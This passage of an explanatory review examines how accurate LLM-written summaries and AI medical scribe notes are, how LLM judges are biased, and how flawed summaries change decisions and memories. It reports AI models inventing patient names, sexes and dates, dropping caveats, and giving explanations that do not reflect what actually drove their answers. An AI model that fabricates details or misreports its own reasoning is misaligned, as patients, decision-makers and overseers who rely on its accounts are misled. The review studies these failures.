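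*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small language models as judges of summaries, though the source documents were no longer than 1,200 tokens. The models compared pairs of summaries, most of which were paraphrases with the same content. The researchers first gave false labels for which summary came from a language model and which from older software, then gave the true ones. When the judges gave only a verdict and an explanation, 76% to 85% of verdicts changed after the correction, although the summaries were the same.

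A different procedure cut this to between 5% and 22%. The judge first wrote notes with supporting quotes, then used those notes, unchanged, to score the summaries, and only then gave a verdict. Simply telling judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped, and it made them more likely to favour a summary padded with redundant text.

Tapwal and colleagues consider stability under irrelevant labels necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge could ignore every label and still quote evidence that did not affect its verdict.

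### Changing the reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning produces the answer, changing it should usually change the answer too. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Jain, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that take audio input. Unlike the judge studies, it concluded that the reasoning generally appeared faithful.

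A revised version of the paper, by Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), describes four changes made to the reasoning of two models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Change to the reasoning | Expected result if the reasoning matters | What the opposite result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off its later steps | The answer changes | The model had already settled on an answer |
| Add a mistake and let the model continue | The answer changes | The model does not follow its own reasoning |
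| Replace it with meaningless text | The answer changes | Only the extra computation helped |
| Paraphrase it | The answer stays the same | The exact wording carried hidden information |

Both models behaved largely as expected. Paraphrasing had almost no effect, and the other changes altered more answers when they affected more of the reasoning.

In the revised paper, the researchers also altered the audio, and the results were less reassuring. When Audio Flamingo 3 received silence, its reasoning often still resembled what it had written about the original sound. On one benchmark, the similarity averaged 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen2.5-Omni more often responded that it could hear nothing. When the researchers added a voice stating a wrong answer, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy at identifying animals fell from about 75% to 25%.

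So the answer depended on the reasoning, but the reasoning was not always based on the audio. A model could do the same with the furniture call, reasoning that furniture companies are struggling and so the call must be pessimistic. Altering that reasoning would change the label, so the explanation would pass this test even if nobody on the call had mentioned the industry's troubles.

Whether a model gives its reason before or after its choice may explain part of the disagreement with the judge studies. *The Silent Judge* and its follow-up required judges to give the choice first. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the choice can't have produced it. The audio models reasoned first, as did the judges that wrote notes before giving a verdict. But reasoning first doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, because the step-by-step reasoning in the study by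 Turpin and colleagues also left out what had influenced the model's answer.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

Incomplete explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers to related questions. Explanations from every model tested made these predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Even for the best models, though, the explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

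A model can also explain its answer by showing how the input would have to change for it to answer differently. For the furniture call, it might rewrite the manager's remarks so that it would no longer label the call pessimistic. Someone can then run the model on the rewritten version to check whether the label changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at making edits that changed their own decisions. One style of prompt produced edits that were smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the model's decision, so an edit that looks convincing still needs testing.

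### The missing test on long transcripts

Almost none of this evidence comes from long transcripts. Khan and Bhuyan used passages of about 100 tokens, the judges compared short texts, and the audio models answered questions about clips. Only the podcast study used transcripts of people talking, but it examined them a minute at a time and did not test what influenced the model's answers.

The missing experiment would apply the deletion test to whole meetings and calls:

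1. A model labels each transcript and quotes its main reason.
2. People mark every other passage that makes the same point.
3. Researchers prepare one version without the quote, another without any of the marked passages or the quote, and a third without unrelated passages of the same total length.
4. The model labels each version many times.

If the label changed only when all the matching passages were removed, the point behind the quote probably influenced the model, even though that particular quote wasn't necessary. If the label never changed, the stated reason was probably not the real one. The marking would have to be thorough, because a single missed paraphrase could keep the label from changing and make a faithful explanation look false.

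## Why error rates differ so much between evaluations

Published rates of invented content in medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting such studies. Some models are better than others, but the same summaries can also produce very different rates depending on what evaluators count, how serious an error has to be, what they compare the summaries with and who checks them.

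In the summary of Ana and Ben's meeting, an evaluator who counts only contradictions would find one error among the three claims, a rate of 33%. An evaluator who also counts unsupported claims and takes a strict view of Ana's guess would find three errors, a rate of 100%.

### Sentences, facts and whole notes

The 1.47% comes from a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, who have ties to a company that sells this kind of software. *One note in three*, the census of AI scribes, calls it the largest sentence-by-sentence check of notes written by language models. Fifty doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences and found invented content in 1.47% of them, and omissions in 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences.

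A clinician signs a whole note, not a sentence. If a note has 30 sentences, and each has the same independent chance of containing an invention, then

**Share of notes with an invention** = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

At the same error rate per sentence, the share of notes with at least one error would be 14% for notes of ten sentences and 59% for notes of sixty. A product that writes long notes can therefore have a higher error rate per note than a rival whose sentences are no more reliable.

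Treating inventions as independent across sentences is a strong assumption, because a model that invents a name may repeat it throughout the note. At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note contains 0.44 inventions on average. If inventions always occurred three to a note, only about 15% of notes would contain any.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) counted errors per note. Medical residents and researchers read 11 scripts, based on real consultations, aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The residents found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes, an average of 2.9 per note, and 70% of the notes had at least one error.

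At the other extreme, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, counted single data points, such as the name or strength of a drug. A scribe that received video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 wrong, or about 2%. The difference between this 2% and the 70% does not mean that this scribe was 35 times as accurate as the others.

### How serious an error has to be

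Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five digital scribes. They graded the notes against lists of key facts that two clinical experts had drawn up for each case. On average, 26.3% of the facts were missing or wrong, or 16.4 errors per case. Two clinicians judged that only 3.0 of those could have caused moderate or severe harm. Either number could be reported as "errors per consultation", depending on whether the count includes all errors or only the potentially harmful ones.

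An overall quality rating can hide errors. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, found deleted words or omissions with all six scribes they tested, yet rated every scribe's medical notes good or excellent.

Companies that sell AI scribes also choose what counts as an error. *One note in three* cites a company that published a score of 90.2% for capturing information, but counted a missing fact only if the gap was major or critical. Researchers at another company flagged 35.2% of the content in a set of notes as unsupported, but only 9.1% in the same notes when they accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported.

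### What the summary is compared with

Anderson and colleagues used lists, fixed in advance, of the facts a note should contain. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) instead asked physicians to assess AI drafts from their own clinics. The physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes. That is probably an undercount, because a physician who has forgotten a detail will not notice that it is missing. Biro and colleagues similarly note that a reader can recognise an addition on the page but must recall a fact to notice its omission.

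A reference note written by someone who was in the room can include things that nobody said aloud, as in Hossain and colleagues' rehabilitation sessions. A model scored against such a note loses marks for not reporting them.

### A census of three AI scribes

*One note in three* measured both the errors in a set of notes and how much the error count depended on the checking method. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes: 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American consultations, and 40 consultations the researchers wrote themselves. Two products received the audio. The third received the transcript and wrote two notes per consultation in different formats, for a total of 565 notes across the three products.

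The count had three stages:

1. **Discovery.** Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. **Filtering.** The researchers dropped the candidates that the model had rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. **Refutation.** Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute every remaining candidate. A finding counted if both models upheld it. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

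This left 618 findings. Because several searches sometimes found the same mistake, the researchers estimate that these represent about 265 distinct errors. Of the 565 notes, 177 had at least one finding (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0–35.6%). If the 265 errors had been spread randomly, about 37% of notes would have had at least one, so the errors were somewhat clustered.

The headline error rate also depends on the mix of consultations. The rate was 43.4% for the British recordings and between 13% and 19% for the two sets of consultations that the researchers wrote. It ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three products, but these figures don't rank the products fairly because the one with the lowest rate was the only one that received a transcript instead of audio.

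#### Invented identities and dates

The products had no patient records and often made up missing details. A patient who gave his name as John Smith was described as "a 32-year-old woman". Another, whose name was inaudible, was called "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Invented names and sexes accounted for 93 findings. Another 44 concerned dates. For example, pain that "started yesterday" was recorded as beginning on August 9, 2026, because the products worked out "yesterday" from the day the researchers ran the test.

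In a clinic, a patient record might supply the name and sex, and the scribe would know the date of the visit. Excluding findings about name and sex and findings about the date lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8% (20.8–29.0%). These two groups made up 22% of all findings, but excluding them cleared only 37 of the 177 flagged notes, because the other 140 contained other errors. The 24.8% doesn't predict the rate in a clinic, since a patient record could also prevent other errors.

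#### What the clinicians checked

A physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed 21 of the findings and judged 20 genuine. An independent clinician reviewed 12 others and accepted all of them. These reviews suggest that few of the 618 findings were false alarms.

The two clinicians also saw 13 candidate errors that the models had rated important but rejected. They didn't know which ones had been rejected, and they judged all 13 genuine. The method therefore seems to reject real errors, which would make 31.3% an underestimate. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and none of the items was a deliberately false claim. They may have tended to agree with whatever the researchers showed them.

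The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and one of the paper's main recommendations is that buyers ask how a company measured its error rate. They used no Composo product in the checking. They published their prompts and the models' verdicts but withheld the notes and the product names, so outsiders can repeat the method but cannot recheck each product's figures.

### The same notes under strict and lenient instructions

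The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the candidates again, from 115 of the notes. The original instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, or if the model was uncertain. The new instruction was to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, its settings and the evidence stayed the same.

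| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, Claude upheld 902 candidates it had previously rejected and rejected none it had previously upheld. The choice of model also mattered, as GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude under the same strict instruction. But using both models, with a third to settle disagreements, changed the share of candidates upheld by only one percentage point compared with Claude alone.

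A company could truthfully report that either 28% or 97% of these notes contain an error. Neither is the true rate, because the two instructions set different standards for what counts as an error. The difference is clearest for text under the wrong heading, where the strict reviewers upheld 4.3% of candidate errors and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Most reviewers would move such text if they noticed it, but it is easy to argue that nothing in the note is false.

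The lenient figure comes from a single review by one model. The experiment also did not vary the discovery stage, and a different search could have changed the rates further.

Human reviewers are not a fixed standard either. *One note in three* cites a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real, and their agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a company's study of its own scribe, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. The census's two clinicians were more lenient than the models, but they judged errors a model had already flagged, whereas the clinicians in the company's study had to find the errors themselves.

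### Why omissions are 23% of errors in one audit and 86% in another

Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's in Biro and colleagues' study. They made up 76.3% of errors in Anderson and colleagues' study and 86.3% in a 2024 study by Kernberg and colleagues, which used ChatGPT-4 to write notes from transcripts, but 23.1% in the census.

The share of errors that are omissions can differ between evaluations even if every system omits equally often. Suppose one reviewer finds eight omissions and two other errors in a note, so omissions are 80% of the total. If a second reviewer finds the same eight omissions and 24 other errors, the share is 25%.

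The census's strict instruction also favoured errors that reviewers could check against the text. The reviewing models upheld 32.2% of candidate errors about wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of those about fabricated content, but only 6.1% of those about omissions, because whether a fact belongs in a note is a matter of judgement. They also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere in the note. When GPT-5.5, one of the original reviewers, re-examined 40 rejected omissions, it gave this reason for ten.

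Strictness doesn't explain the whole gap. In the sample that the researchers reviewed twice, omissions were only 31.1% of the candidates before any review, so the share would have been far below 54% even if they had upheld every candidate. The rest must come from differences in the search, the products or the consultations. Language models are poor at noticing omissions, so the searches may have missed more of them than human reviewers would have.

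The product matters, since the same reviewers found shares 29 percentage points apart for Biro and colleagues' two scribes. Video input may also matter, as only 10 of the 46 errors by Menz and colleagues' scribe, which had video, were omissions.

The results are closer when two studies use the same unit. Taylor and colleagues' physicians reported omissions in 18% of notes, and the census found them in 15.4% (12.0–19.0%). The methods were so different that the similarity could be a coincidence, but the census's figure does show that omissions by its scribes were not rare.

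### Ten ways to misreport a conversation

Broad categories such as "omission" and "addition" miss some errors specific to conversation. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) defines ten types of error. People marked each type in 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of typed chats between a person and an AI assistant. Four LLM judges then looked for the same errors.

The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy. This is the average of the percentage of flawed summaries that the judge flagged and the percentage of other summaries that it passed, so guessing scores 50%.

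| Error type | What the summary does | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed turn | Leaves out a whole turn | 82.9% | 60.3% | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| Wrong turn sequence | Reports turns in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Viewpoint distortion | Presents what a speaker said as a fact | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
| Extrinsic context | Adds an outside explanation or reason | 72.9% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 63.5% |
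| Speaker misattribution | Credits a remark to the wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Wrong linking | Connects details that don't belong together | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Extrinsic conversation | Adds a remark that nobody made | 62.8% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| Changed meaning | Alters the wording so that the meaning changes | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Speaker identity bias | Assumes a speaker's gender or race, for example | – | – | – | – |
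| Missed conversation | Leaves out any detail at all | – | – | – | – |

GPT-5 did best on missed turns, despite the evidence that judges overlook omissions. The judges assessed each turn of the conversation separately, so they had specific content to look for in the summary, which may explain the difference. This approach resembles the list-and-check methods that worked for clinical notes.

All four judges performed near chance at detecting changed meaning, a type of error that includes exaggeration and turning a question into a statement. Many cases where a summary presents a tentative plan as firm or drops a hedge would belong to this type. The researchers suspect that the judges tolerated more change than the people did, and describe their own marking as moderately harsh. The low scores may therefore reflect different thresholds as well as missed errors.

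The definition of an incomplete summary alone made a large difference. Ramnath and colleagues found that 29.7% of the summaries were incomplete under the "missed turn" definition and 73.4% under the "missed conversation" definition. They did not test judges on the second definition because they consider it unrealistically harsh for a summary.

Speaker identity bias never occurred in the chats, and the researchers think one reason is that the speakers were labelled only "Human" and "Assistant". In the census, the scribes could guess at identity from names and voices, and invented details about identity were the second-largest group of findings. A rate of zero can mean that the model had little opportunity to make the error in the test material.

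The chats were short, at 4 to 20 turns, and had none of the interruptions or recognition errors of speech. The errors still occurred in similar places to those in longer material. Most of the missed turns came from the middle of the conversation, and added content was most common at the end of the summary.

### When summaries stay accurate but become vague

*SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) scored faithfulness and coverage separately because a single quality score can hide a loss of detail. It used phone conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian, averaging about ten minutes. GPT-4o wrote 200-word English summaries, first from human translations and then from machine transcripts translated by another program.

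For faithfulness, GPT-4o split each summary into single facts, and a smaller model checked whether the human translation supported each one. For coverage, GPT-4o made five lists of the 20 most important facts in the conversation, and the smaller model checked whether the summary included them.

The machine transcripts and translations cut coverage nearly in half, while faithfulness stayed at about 90%. GPT-4o wrote in more general terms when given the garbled text. In one Spanish conversation, "personal matters involving health, family, and home renovations" became "various personal and familial updates", which is accurate but gives almost no detail. Coverage of that conversation fell from 60% to 20%, and faithfulness from 94% to 84%.

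The choice of measure also changes which model looks best. When four models summarised the human translations, GPT-4o was the most faithful, while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest coverage but the lowest faithfulness.

The faithfulness scores are probably too high. In a separate test on phone conversations, the smaller model accepted 92% of supported statements at the threshold the researchers chose, but rejected only 40% of unsupported ones. Some of the test's labels were wrong, so these figures are uncertain. The coverage scores have better support. Twelve people ranked summaries by how informative and how accurate they were. Coverage had a correlation of 0.475 with the rankings for informativeness, compared with 0.259 between faithfulness and the rankings for accuracy. The twelve agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs of summaries.

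### When the order of two summaries decides the winner

Some evaluations ask a judge which of two summaries is better instead of counting errors. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such verdicts are stable. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four models, including one of the summarisers, judged the summaries.

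Length had a large effect on which summary won. Among the original summaries, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. After the models revised their summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, that figure fell to 57%.

After controlling for length, the researchers showed each pair of summaries in both orders. Judges that had to pick a winner changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs when the order was reversed, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, they favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last.

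DeepSeek-V3.1 had the strongest bias. It chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came first. If two models were equally good, the one whose summaries always came first would win about 76% of its comparisons.

Running each comparison in both orders shows whether a judge's verdict depends on the order, and Belem and colleagues did this when they compared the certainty of two texts. Zarei and colleagues also let judges answer "equal" and had them write an assessment of each summary before choosing. Together, the two changes reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65% when judges rated each quality of the summaries separately. When judges gave one overall verdict, offering "equal" without the written assessment increased inconsistency in six of the eight combinations.

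With both changes, the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. They called the summaries equal in both orders more than half the time. Nobody rated the summaries by hand, so the results show how consistent the judges were but not how often they were right.

The judges were least consistent about how informative a summary was. Even with both changes, their verdicts on this depended on the order in a median of 43% of comparisons, compared with 4% for fluency. Informativeness is the closest of the four qualities to coverage, so these judges were least reliable on whether a summary kept the important facts.

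## What readers do with a flawed summary

Suppose a better summary of Ana and Ben's meeting reads: "Ben says launch is on the 19th. The price quote is about 40,000, unconfirmed. Asked whether Ben's team had enough staff, Ana said it had been under a lot of pressure." The transcript supports every sentence, so the summary's faithfulness is 100%. But the summary doesn't mention legal's approval, so a colleague who relied on it could announce the launch without that approval.

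An error is material if it changes what a reader would decide, believe or check. The missing sign-off changes a decision. Reporting Ana's guess as a firm price of 40,000 changes what readers check, because they are unlikely to ask a supplier to confirm a price that looks settled. An error can be material to one reader and not to another. A wrong launch date matters to whoever books the venue, but not to an accountant who needs only the quote.

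When evaluators grade an error in a clinical note as critical, they are predicting its effect. A more direct test is to have one reader make a decision using the source and another using the summary, then compare their decisions.

### Summaries that changed an investment decision

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, ran this test with language models as the readers. They used 297 earnings-call transcripts and 300 written documents from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms. The written documents were the part of each quarterly report in which managers discuss the results. For each document, the test worked like this:

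1. A compressing model reduced the document to 20 bullet points, usually 4% to 5% of its original length.
2. A deciding model read the original and gave probabilities that the share would lose more than 5% in the next quarter (bearish), gain more than 5% (bullish) or do neither (neutral). It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the results.
3. The same deciding model did the same with the summary.
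4. If the most likely outcome differed, the researchers counted a flip.

They also measured smaller changes in the probabilities:

**Belief shift** = ½ × the sum of the changes in the three probabilities, ignoring plus and minus signs

In an invented example, a model that reads the source assigns probabilities of 0.2 to bearish, 0.5 to neutral and 0.3 to bullish. After reading the summary, it assigns 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The belief shift is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2, and the decision changes from neutral to bullish.

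Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the decisions, and the table averages their results. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote summaries for the last two methods.

| What the deciding model read | Calls: flips | Calls: belief shift | Reports: flips | Reports: belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original again | 5.7% | 0.041 | 7.0% | 0.050 |
| Plain summary | 24.9% | 0.128 | 31.5% | 0.153 |
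| Summary written in chunks | 29.8% | 0.138 | 30.1% | 0.133 |
| Summary told to keep context | 22.1% | 0.111 | 21.2% | 0.096 |
| Two models' summaries merged | 21.7% | 0.114 | 25.6% | 0.121 |
| Better of two summaries, chosen by an agent | 19.9% | 0.106 | 19.5% | 0.096 |

The first row shows how often a model changed its decision on rereading, without any summary. Plain summaries of calls flipped the decision more than four times as often. Flips stayed well above the rereading rate even when summaries were lengthened to 40 bullet points.

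#### What the summaries lost

Lee and colleagues had a model sort the facts in each document into headline results, context and boilerplate. Context included caveats, comparisons and anything else that affected how to read a headline result. Context made up 25% of the facts in the written reports but only 9% in their summaries. Summaries of calls kept most of the context, probably because the transcripts were shorter, so more fitted into 20 bullet points.

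The researchers then added some of the missing facts back to summaries that had flipped a decision. Restoring context returned the model to its original decision for 37% of the reports, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. For calls, restoring context did so 33% of the time, compared with 19% to 27% for the other facts. Missing context therefore explains some of the flips, but the evidence is weaker for calls, and most decisions stayed flipped in both groups.

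Depending on the model that wrote them, summaries also made particular companies look better or worse than the source did. When two of the four models tested summarised the same document, their summaries led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. An investor who always used one model could get consistently slanted summaries without knowing it.

#### Choosing between two summaries

The proposed method starts with two summaries by different models, both told to keep context. An agent (a model that can use search tools) looks for claims on which the summaries differ and checks them against short passages of the source. It then selects the summary that overstates the source less or, if they are about equal, the one that covers more of the relevant passages. It cannot edit either summary, because edits in early trials tended to damage the context and cause more flips.

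On a Lockheed Martin earnings call, for example, managers described Golden Dome, a US missile-defence project, as an opportunity whose value they could not yet estimate. They also warned that charges the company had already taken on older programmes did not guarantee an end to the problems.

| Version | Golden Dome | Older programmes | Gemini's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Fluid and not yet quantifiable | No guarantee of zero future issues | Neutral |
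| GPT-5.4 mini's summary | Part of "the main new upside" | Warning left out | Bullish |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summary | Not quantifiable until the design and budget are set | Warning kept | Neutral |

The agent chose DeepSeek's summary without seeing any of the decisions. GPT's summary had dropped both qualifications, one by certainty distortion and the other by omission. The two summaries may also have differed in other bullet points, so the example does not prove that these two changes caused the flip.

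Most of the method's advantage on the written reports came from the instruction to keep context. Adding the agent did not significantly reduce flips further. On calls, the method beat plain summaries by a statistically significant margin with Gemini as the decider but not with Claude, and the method still flipped about one decision in five.

A flip also doesn't mean the new decision was worse, because the share price might have moved the way the summary suggested. Lee and colleagues addressed this by measuring how well a commercial forecasting product's predicted ranking of companies matched their actual returns. The match was 8.3% better with their method than with the full documents, while plain summaries made it worse. They give only relative changes, so it isn't clear how good the forecasts were to begin with.

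Language models made all of these decisions, and they were instructed to ignore everything outside the text. A human analyst may know the company and can open the transcript when a claim looks odd. The result applies most directly to software in which one model summarises and another acts on the summary, as in the Japanese study where summaries caused a detector to miss misleading health videos. There is some evidence that summaries sway people too. Lee and colleagues cite Alessa and colleagues, who found that text written by language models can shift what people choose to buy.

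### Readers who saw the event themselves

Someone who attended a meeting can check the summary against their own memory. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how well this protects people, though they used a video clip rather than a conversation.

The clip was an animation, about 25 seconds long, in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 331 people each watched one version and returned 24 to 48 hours later, and 328 remained after attention checks. They read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 two-option questions about the video.

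Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The odds of a correct answer were about six times as high with the accurate summary. When asked whether the scene took place by day or night, 96.6% answered correctly, so people had not simply forgotten the video.

The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that this made no difference, and neither did participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it.

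The gap may reflect help from the accurate summary as well as harm from the flawed one, because the accurate summary could have reminded people of a sign they had half forgotten. With about 160 people in each group (assuming equal groups), 44.8% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing, although SmarterArticles describes it as worse than a coin toss. The test also cannot distinguish a changed memory from a missing one, because someone who never noticed the sign would have had to rely on the summary.

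The researchers also created the sign error themselves, by swapping the signs in AI-written summaries. In a separate test, they asked ChatGPT and Gemini for 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The experiment shows how a plausible wrong detail can affect memory, but it did not test the effect of leaving out the collision, which was the models' most serious failure.

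Ana would probably remember that she had only guessed at the price, since she said it herself. The chair heard it once in an hour of other remarks, and might be more like the people who watched the clip. If the chair read "The quote is 40,000" the next day, the summary could replace the memory the chair would need to spot the error.

Scepticism may not help much either. In *First Impressions* (2026), most people who saw both AI summaries and user reviews said they trusted the reviews more. But the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. A warning to distrust AI would do little for readers who already distrust it and don't notice its effect on them.

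### What a clinician's signature catches

A clinician is supposed to check an AI scribe's draft before it enters the record. The argument is that this check makes errors in the draft tolerable, because someone who heard the conversation will correct them and take responsibility for the result. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites supporting evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition.

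That large reduction may not carry over to summaries. A fluent sentence about an examination that never took place doesn't look wrong on the page the way a misheard word often does, and omissions can be even harder to spot.

Biro and colleagues, who also counted errors in scribes' notes, tested whether reviewers catch errors by planting some in AI drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained either factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions.

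According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. They sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Even so, 75% of physicians considered the drafts safe.

Thirteen to 15 out of 20 is 65% to 75%, well above the share of drafts that went out unedited, so some physicians seem to have changed a draft and still left the error in. A record that a clinician edited a note is therefore weak evidence that the note is right.

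The study was small, and the drafts were replies to written messages. A clinician who signs a scribe's note was in the consultation and may notice an invented symptom at once. But this depends on memory, which fades over a day of appointments and which the draft may alter. Having a clinician check and sign the note makes somebody responsible for it and probably removes many obvious errors, but on this evidence it is not a good reason to accept a scribe that often leaves out important facts. Reviewers would have a better chance of catching omissions with the transcript open, or with an automated check that lists facts the note may have left out.

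#### Time saved and time spent checking

*Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed UK general practitioners, roughly 140 of whom used an AI scribe. Of those users, 80% said it reduced the time they spent on documentation, and 70% said it reduced their mental workload. More than half rated its notes as better than standard ones. But about a third said that errors occurred often or always, and 20 users described the implications as significant or critical.

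Those savings are self-reported, as are most of those in a research review that the editorial *AI Scribes* summarises. Measured results from a trial at nine National Health Service (NHS) sites also suggest savings. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter, according to *AI-Powered Notes Could Restore Face-to-Face Time in Consultations, Experts Suggest*.

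Careful checking would use up some of the time saved. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, a doctor with 20 appointments would spend an hour and a half a day editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that mistakes in drafted replies to patients can also take up doctors' time. A doctor can save more time by checking less, so anyone measuring time saved should also count the errors that remain in the signed notes.

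### Patients who found the mistake

Patients sometimes notice errors in a note that a health professional has missed. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, collected 44 accounts from the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), and several came from patients who had noticed such errors. One, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Another, who said they have a communication disability, found notes that did not match what they had meant to say.

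*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases from a Healthwatch warning. One scribe dropped "null" from the result "null demyelination", so a patient was wrongly told they had a kind of nerve damage associated with multiple sclerosis. Another summary left out a consultant's instruction to request a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A patient might catch the false diagnosis by asking about it, but would have to remember the instruction to notice it was missing.

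Because people chose to send in these accounts, they don't show how common such errors are. At least one account described a letter that was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes' records are more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes.

Healthwatch also commissioned a representative poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. It found that 38% supported introducing scribes across healthcare and 37% opposed it, though strong opponents (21%) outnumbered strong supporters (11%). Sixty-nine percent said they would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's output.

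Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of a scribe being used. Many of their clinicians may not have used one, but patients who don't know that software drafted their notes have less reason to read them closely. Among those polled, 81% wanted clinicians to tell them and ask for consent before using a scribe.
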